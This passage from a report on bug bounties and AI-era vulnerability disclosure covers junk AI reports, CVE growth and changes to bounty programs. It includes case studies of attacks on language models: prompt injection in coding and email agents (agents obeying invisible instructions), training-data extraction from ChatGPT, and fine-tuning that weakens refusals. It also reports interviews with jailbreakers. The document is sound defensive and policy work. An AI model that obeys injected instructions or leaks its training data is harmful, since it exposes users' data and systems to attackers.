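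The drop in junk reports coincided with curl's decision to stop paying bounties, but AI models also improved during those months. Developers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, and curl's decision cannot explain a change in all of them.

Google has had the opposite experience. Its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program pays for flaws in free software that Google releases, such as the programming language Go. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that on October 1 Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in the products themselves. The company blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", but gave no figures. It still accepts some of these reports through its cloud program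 and has promised an update in early 2027.

By then Stenberg considered "slop" (careless AI output) practically gone from curl's reports. The obvious difference is that Google was still paying for reports and curl was not. This supports the view that money attracts bad reports even when good AI tools exist, since someone who is paid by result has little reason to use them carefully. But the comparison is only suggestive, because Google and curl may count different things as invalid, and a program with a famous name attracts more beginners.

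In July, GitHub announced a permanent bug bounty program for invited researchers and lower fixed rewards for everyone else.

| Severity | Public program | Invited researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub cut its public bug bounty rewards by at least half at every level, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Before the cut, a critical finding earned $20,000 to more than $30,000. The change makes mass submission less profitable, but it also lowers pay for careful newcomers.

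A researcher can earn an invitation to GitHub's invitation-only program with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. That program pays more for a medium flaw than the public program pays for a high one. GitHub's slogan is that researchers earn more by submitting better reports, not more of them. Inviting researchers for seven low findings partly contradicts this, because findings worth $1,750 in total can quadruple their later rewards for low and high findings.

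### The real rise in flaws found by AI

Recorded vulnerabilities have increased along with invalid reports. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The 2026 count already exceeds the 70,135 one analyst had forecast for the whole year. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October, and the count rose in every class of vulnerability.

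CVE records have passed at least some checks, so junk reports cannot explain much of the rise in their number. AI's share of the rise is harder to establish. An AI system was credited with the discovery in 268 records in 2025 and in 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. That difference accounts for only about 4% of the total increase, but this is a minimum because most records do not name the tool used.

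Other evidence makes a larger role for AI plausible. Among the flaws Lbath and colleagues could date, those at least ten years old and rated high or critical appeared 6 to 11 times as often each month from July to October 2026 as in 2025. People had already had years to find these flaws with older methods. But the age is known for only 2% to 3% of records outside the Linux kernel, and some vendors may have searched harder.

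Outside finders did not produce most of the growth. Vendors and projects issued 2.8 times as many records for their own software as a year earlier, while third parties, such as researchers and bounty programs, issued 1.6 times as many. This suggests that many owners now scan their own code. When a scan can find a flaw, a bounty would pay an outsider for what the company's own tools might have found the next week.

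The count covers all software, so it shows what AI can find but doesn't measure how many flaws AI systems themselves have. A jailbreak of a hosted model would not normally increase the count, even if researchers used AI tools to find it.

Published rates of valid findings vary widely, partly because "valid" has several meanings. Lbath and colleagues cite about 5% for curl's reports in 2025, 72% for 886 closed HackerOne reports from the AI company XBOW, and 97% at wolfSSL, which makes encryption software. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The developers confirmed five as vulnerabilities. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was wrong and came with a suggested fix that would have created the reported problem.

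The scanner's accuracy was therefore 11% counting only vulnerabilities and 91% counting any real bug. Curl had just raised its standard for classifying a bug as a low-severity vulnerability, which lowered the first figure. A bounty manager would reject most of these reports, although nearly all identified something to fix.

In many projects, fixing flaws now takes longer than finding them. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed 5% of the 3,216 findings that Anthropic sent them directly and 25% of the 1,871 that an outside firm had reviewed first. For Google's AI agent Big Sleep, they had fixed 94% of 87 reported flaws. The programs differ in age, targets and severity, so the gap does not prove that careful selection leads to more fixes. Still, maintainers are more likely to get through a small number of well-chosen reports.

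### Deposits, reputation and proof

A deposit is the most direct way to discourage bad reports. The sender pays a small sum and gets it back if the report is valid. For a report with a chance p of earning a reward R, and a deposit D, the sender's expected gain is

p × R − (1 − p) × D

In the earlier example, each report had a 0.5% chance of being right and the reward was $2,000, so a deposit of just over $10 would eliminate the profit from mass submission. A researcher with an even chance of being right would forfeit only about $5 per report on average.

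The deposit is small, but it still excludes people. Some finders have no bank card that works abroad, and others want to remain anonymous. Requiring a deposit also adds an expense to safety reports that pay nothing. A job applicant who notices that an assistant marks down older people has nothing to gain from paying $10 to report it. A vendor that keeps the deposit when it rejects a report has a small incentive to reject more reports. Returning the deposit for any honest mistake would help, but someone would have to judge whether each mistake was honest.

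Many programs rely on reputation instead. GitHub now requires a minimum HackerOne score, which is based on a researcher's earlier reports. People below the threshold can make up to four initial submissions. If each of a newcomer's reports has about a 16% chance of being a confirmed vulnerability, which is curl's average, there is about a 50% chance that none of the four will be. A careful researcher would do better, but so would a researcher who reported familiar kinds of bugs and avoided disputed ones, which include much of AI security.

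This filter may also exclude the wrong people. Lbath and colleagues found that finders with no earlier credit received 70% of the credits in CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 51% in 2025. Some of these finders may already have had a record on HackerOne or used a new name. Even so, newcomers find a large share of real flaws, and many would have to compete for those few places when they submit their first reports.

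GitHub also requires a working proof of concept showing that the attack succeeds and does real harm. It gives merchandise instead of cash for findings that lead to a fix but show no significant security impact. These rules make reports quicker to check, and they reward people who test their findings.

There is little evidence that requiring proof reduces the number of AI-written reports. Lbath and colleagues found two bounty programs that had adopted the requirement, Google's open-source program and GitHub's, but no measurement of its effect. Google changed its rules in March and froze product reports about half a year later, so the requirement was evidently not enough there. One reason may be that proof has become easy to produce. Stenberg says that producing a demonstration used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work, but "now it's just a prompt or two".

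Flaws that AI tools cannot easily demonstrate are still hard to prove. A researcher can use a program to show in seconds that a server crashes, but needs to test hundreds of CVs to show that a recruiting assistant discriminates. A strict rule on proof also favors researchers who are willing to go further into a live system, which may violate the vendor's safe harbor terms. For flaws in a model's behavior, a vendor could accept the saved prompts and the number of tries and failures as proof, and have its own staff demonstrate the harm.

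Asking people to disclose AI use does not separate good reports from bad. At curl, for example, every report in recent months has involved AI to some extent. Two of the vendors in the 2025 policy study address researchers' use of AI. GitHub accepts AI-assisted reports if a person has checked them.

Since October 26, curl has instead asked people to post low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Over 90% of reports in recent years were below high severity. Curl's developers accept that attackers will see these flaws before most users have the fix. They have given up secrecy for minor flaws because they no longer have enough people to make use of it. The change excludes nobody, although reporters who want to avoid public attention may not like it.

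Programs could also pay for repairs. Lbath and colleagues recommend spending more on review and patches than on further findings, and Google now directs some researchers to a program that rewards security improvements to its open-source projects. Paying for repairs suits open-source software because outsiders can change the code. They cannot repair a hosted model, but programs could pay them for test prompts that check whether the vendor's repair also works when the reported prompt is reworded.

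## Case reports and interviews with people who report flaws

Some finders have published dated accounts of how vendors' staff treated their reports, which a finder can't learn from the rules of a bounty program. Most accounts give only the finder's side, but a few quote the vendors' replies, and some describe how several vendors handled the same report.

### One text-encoding flaw and 19 suppliers

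In 2021, Nicholas Boucher and colleagues found that invisible characters used to mix left-to-right and right-to-left writing could make source code look harmless to a human reviewer while the computer read it differently. The flaw affected most programming languages and many code editors.

According to *Trojan Source*, the team sent its first reports on July 25, 2021, and set a 99-day embargo. It contacted 19 companies and organizations. All of them confirmed receipt, and nine committed to releasing a patch. Eleven had bug bounties, but only five paid, an average of about $2,250.

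Many recipients closed the report at once because it did not resemble a familiar flaw such as SQL injection. An earlier version of *Trojan Source* adds that this was especially common at companies that paid an outside service to screen reports. The team could usually get the report reopened through someone it knew at the company, or by asking the screening service for the company's own security staff. A finder without such contacts could only have asked the screening service. Reports that named specific products at risk worked better than neutral academic descriptions.

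CERT/CC accepted the case on September 9, the day it received the report. It gave the vendors a shared discussion board and brought in three more vendors. On October 18, MITRE issued two CVE identifiers, and the team told a mailing list that reaches the security staff of 21 operating systems. That list allows at most 14 days of secrecy, which was the time left in the embargo. But a search of public code on GitHub found two cases in which recipients had experimented with the technique before the release date.

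The vendors disagreed about who should fix the flaw. GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket changed how they display code. The Java team thought code editors should deal with it, rather than the language. LLVM, which makes tools for turning source code into programs, added the check to a separate tool because it did not want to slow down its compiler.

The same researchers had used similar tricks to mislead AI systems that process language, and reported this to four suppliers. *The Dynamics of Industry-wide Disclosure*, a post on the researchers' blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, says only Google had acted by the time the researchers gave a talk in 2022, though Microsoft later began work on a fix. The post suggests three possible reasons for the limited response: data scientists have a different culture from programmers, large models are slow and expensive to rebuild, and the press took little interest.

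These explanations are plausible, but the comparison is weak. Nine of 19 suppliers committed to a patch in one case, and one of four acted in the other. If both groups had been equally likely to act, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 40% of the time. The products and their repair costs also differed.

*Talking Trojan* (2022) uses the disclosure to compare companies with nonprofits, and suppliers that handled reports themselves with those that outsourced the work. Light Blue Touchpaper's summary, *Talking Trojan* (2022), warns that bug bounties and multi-vendor coordination may conflict. A bounty program serves one vendor, while coordination requires rivals to share what they know.

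### Later reports to many vendors

Providers responded even more unevenly to two later disclosures. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a side channel that lets an eavesdropper learn something about encrypted conversations with a model from the pattern of the traffic. The researchers began notifying 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI addressed the flaw in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to fix it, and several never answered despite repeated messages. The researchers published in November.

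*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) is about prompt injection in AI agents that handle email. The researchers contacted 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged the risk, including all four makers of agent frameworks (software for building agents) and 18 of the 63 makers of finished applications. The reports led to 16 CVE identifiers, but the flaws were still unfixed when the paper came out. The researchers left the identifiers out so that attackers could not use them to find vulnerable products. This was sensible, but it means that customers can't use the paper to look up the products they own.

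### Training data from ChatGPT

Milad Nasr was working on a different attack on July 11, 2023, when he noticed that a certain kind of repetitive prompt made ChatGPT behave strangely. On July 31, his team found that the output contained long passages from a public dataset. ChatGPT was reciting its training data, sometimes including a real person's email address and phone number. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the team's own account, says they sent OpenAI a draft paper on August 30 and published on November 28, after a standard 90-day wait.

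Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) report in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that they recovered over ten thousand training examples for about $200. They also notified the makers of the open models they had studied.

The flaw was first noticed 140 days before publication, and OpenAI knew of it for the last 90 of those days. In early August, several other people independently found the underlying trick, and at least one posted about it on Twitter, but they did not realize that the output was training data. The embargo therefore kept only the explanation secret, and an attacker who saw the trick on Twitter could have worked out the rest.

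Journalists tested the fix after publication. 404 Media tried the attack on ChatGPT and got a refusal. A reporter for The Decoder tried it on a model from the same family through Microsoft's Azure cloud and apparently could still trigger the behavior. Both outlets relied on the researchers for the claim that OpenAI had dealt with the flaw. The Azure test also suggests that a hosted model may need more than one repair, since two companies may host the same model and only one may have added the filter.

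The team had warned in 2023 that blocking one kind of prompt would not make the model forget what it had memorized. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two new attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from popular commercial models. A vendor's records could correctly list the 2023 report as fixed even though the underlying weakness remained.

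### Fixes that users hear about late

The vendors in the ChatGPT and *Whisper Leak* cases changed their own servers, and much of what the public knows about those changes comes from the researchers' papers. During an embargo, everyone involved has agreed to keep the fix quiet, but continued silence afterwards can leave users uninformed. Someone who discussed a medical problem with a chatbot in July 2025 might want to know that an eavesdropper could have guessed the topic, and might not have found out if the *Whisper Leak* researchers had never published.

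Researchers can also withhold information. The disclosure statement in *Whisper Leak* names the four companies that fixed the flaw but not those that declined or stayed silent. Omitting those names protects users of the unfixed services from some extra attention by attackers, but it also protects the companies from embarrassment and leaves their customers unaware that they should switch.

### A month of flaws in coding agents

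Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, did name companies. In August 2025, he published 29 posts on his blog, Embrace the Red, mostly about prompt injection in AI agents that write code. Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025) says he had reported the vulnerabilities to the vendors first. Many vendors fixed them quickly, some within days. Others ignored his reports for months, and a few stopped replying. Some of the flaws were still open when the series began.

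Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, 16 of which cover just five products (Amp Code, Devin, Google's Jules, Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf). Four of the five had a similar flaw, in which the agent followed instructions that were invisible to a person reading the same text. Only two post titles include a CVE identifier, one for Claude Code and one for GitHub Copilot. Other flaws may have identifiers that the titles omit, but a researcher who searched the titles only for CVE identifiers would miss most of the series.

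Rehberger wanted to teach developers and users about these risks and to put pressure on vendors. Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025) states that he meant to highlight unresponsive companies "to encourage accountability and timely action". These are his own accounts, and a vendor that seemed to ignore him may have been working on a difficult repair, since outsiders can't tell the difference when a vendor is silent. A vendor could avoid seeming unresponsive by sending a short progress report every few weeks.

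People also differ on how new the flaws were. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, called them "classic prompt injection problems". *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), a conference paper about the project, counts over two dozen "previously unknown" vulnerabilities. Both descriptions can be correct, because the type of attack was almost three years old but nobody had publicly shown that these products had the flaws.

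### Four replies to one report

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes an attack that combines prompt injection with hallucination in AI agents. It also includes replies from four vendors, which makes it easier to judge both sides.

| Vendor | Date of reply in 2026 | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cline | March 4 | The risk exists in any use of language models; it will consider warnings or other protections |
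| Cursor | March 23 | Ineligible for a bounty, because the user asks the agent to run untrusted instructions |
| OpenAI | May 6 | Out of scope unless the attack has a further, verifiable effect on security |
| OpenClaw | May 6 | Out of scope, because a trusted person installs the malicious add-on |

Much like GitHub, Cursor and OpenClaw argue that the user chose to trust the attacker's material. That argument is weaker when the attack involves hallucination, because the user may have asked for something legitimate and the agent may have supplied the wrong name. OpenClaw could still decide differently. It asks for evidence that the attack gets past a specific control, such as an approval step, and says the report identified none.

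OpenAI's answer is harder to reconcile with its own Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts some reports of prompt injection against its agents. The reply came through the bounty company Bugcrowd and cited the exclusion for the content of prompts and responses. The screener may have applied the wrong rule, or the report may not have shown the kind of harm the program requires. The researchers also reported the problem directly to security engineers at OpenAI, much as Boucher's team had bypassed the companies that screened its reports.

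None of the four replies promised a fix, and the flaw still became public when the paper came out in July. The rejections may even have made publication easier, since a finder has little reason to wait once the vendor has closed the report.

### Two disclosures that went smoothly

*No, of Course I Can!* (2025) describes an attack through fine-tuning, a service that lets customers train a model further on their own examples. The researchers found that harmless-looking examples could weaken a model's refusals. They told OpenAI on January 17, 2025, and filed a formal security report on January 23. OpenAI acknowledged the flaw and paid a bounty on February 21. OpenAI and Anthropic approved short statements for the paper confirming that they understood the vulnerability and had given permission to publish.

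The vendors' side is unusually clear because they approved the wording of their statements. Neither statement mentions a fix, however. The disclosure went well for the researchers, who got a reply, a reward and a paper, but it is unclear how much safer it made users.

In an earlier case, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) was published only after the affected products had protections in place. The researchers also sent advance copies to companies that might have had the flaw, even when they could not confirm it. Another team independently discovered the same vulnerability at about the same time, so the researchers had good reason to think that staying silent would not have kept it secret for long.

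### Interviews with people who attack models

Case reports come from people who chose to report something and then write about it, while interviews can also reach some people who did not. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave. They began with the most active participants in online discussions and asked each one to suggest others. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, and lasted nearly an hour on average. The participants included Microsoft and Google staff, students, an artist and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. Almost all were men. The researchers approached 12 people who were not men, and four agreed to take part.

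The participants' main motives were curiosity and fun, along with some concern about the harm that models could do. All said they meant no harm. They compared their work to alchemy or magic and freely built on one another's prompts. They were also careful to give credit, and one insisted that most of the examples in his popular blog post came from other people.

These findings describe a small community before OpenAI opened its bug bounty, when there were few opportunities to earn money from jailbreaks. The sampling method favored people who shared their results openly, so it would have missed those who reported flaws privately, sold them or used them for crime. The study therefore can't show that money matters little to people who find AI flaws today. Inie and colleagues also chose not to count how many participants held each view, because they wanted to map the range of motives.

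Studies of ordinary bug hunting provide some evidence on why people give up. *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* summarizes earlier research in which finders repeatedly complained about slow replies, arguments over severity and too little feedback. Academics described inconsistent treatment and sometimes hostility.

In *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review...*, Ayala, Ngo and Garcia studied maintainers who had received vulnerability reports through the bounty platform huntr. These maintainers often have no security training and little or no money for rewards. The study focused on projects that had fixed valid vulnerabilities reported through huntr, so it would tend to miss maintainers who ignored their reports or stopped using the platform.

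### Motives and routes

A finder's motive affects where a flaw ends up, because each route offers something different.

| Motive | Private report without pay | Bug bounty | Academic paper | Public post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Nothing | A reward if the flaw is in scope | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |
| Reputation | Perhaps a credit in an advisory | A score on the platform | Strong among researchers, but slow | Immediate |
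| Curiosity | Little, unless the vendor explains the cause | Little beyond the search itself | Time and space to study the cause | Other people's ideas and variations |
| Public safety | Good if the vendor acts | Good if the vendor acts | Warns everyone, usually after a delay | Warns users and attackers at once |

People who find jailbreaks for fun have the least to gain from reporting them privately. A public post brings recognition and contact with others who share the hobby, while a vendor's form may bring only an automatic reply. According to *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025), some finders also post on social media for fear of losing credit, "so they don't get scooped".

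Vendors could make private reports more attractive without paying for them. They could record the date of each report and credit the finder when the flaw becomes public, which would protect the finder's claim to have found it first. They could also explain what caused the flaw, which may matter more than a small gift to someone motivated by curiosity. A finder who cares mainly about public safety needs to know how the vendor responded to the report, such as the date of a fix or the vendor's decision not to make one.

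### Why the published cases are a poor sample

Published cases can overstate how often reports lead to disputes, because a dispute makes a better story than a quick repair. Suppose that 20 of every 100 reports end in a dispute, and that finders write about half of the disputes but only one in 20 of the other cases. The public will see 10 disputes and 4 other cases, so about 71% of published cases will involve a dispute, although the true share is 20%. Rehberger's series included flaws that vendors had fixed promptly, but its stated purpose gave him a reason to emphasize those they had not.

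Some pressures lead people to understate conflict with vendors. A researcher who hopes for continued access may describe a difficult vendor politely, and someone who signed a confidentiality agreement may be unable to describe the case at all. Light Blue Touchpaper notes that security papers usually say little about how vendors handled the disclosure. On balance, the published cases probably still overstate conflict, but nobody knows by how much.

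Case reports and interviews more clearly overstate the share of flaws that are new, because a researcher who finds an old trick working on a new product has little to publish. The researcher may not even tell the vendor, as the example of Owiredu-Ashley shows. Yet a vendor's staff may spend most of their time on familiar flaws, which can do just as much damage as new ones.

### A register of all reports

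A public register could correct for this if it included reports that vendors rejected. Each entry would need only the date, the type of flaw, the vendor's decision and reason, and the date of any fix. Readers could then see how often each vendor accepts reports of prompt injection, how long it takes to reply, and how many people report the same flaw. The economic models lack these numbers for AI flaws. If researchers marked reports sent to several companies, the register would repeat the *Trojan Source* comparison every week, with far more than four AI suppliers.

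Existing collections of bounty reports are a partial substitute. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) used 9,942 disclosed reports, of which 1,400 (14%) were invalid, enough to study the reasons for rejection. But at curl in 2025, about 95% of reports turned out not to be vulnerabilities. Curl was an extreme case that year, but the gap suggests that rejected reports are much less likely to become public than accepted ones.

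A complete register would contain many duplicates and invented bugs, and vendors would worry that a high rejection rate made them look careless. Publishing the reason for each rejection would help, because readers could separate those reports from real behavior that the vendor had ruled out of scope. The out-of-scope reports would be the most informative entries, because they would show what vendors exclude and whether a vendor quietly changed its product after closing a report.

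The register would also have to avoid helping attackers. It could withhold technical details of accepted flaws until the vendor fixed them. Rejected reports are harder to handle, since the flaw may be real and nobody is working on it. The register could give the vendor, for example, 30 days to reopen a rejected report before making the details public. A vendor that still considered the behavior harmless would have little ground to object.
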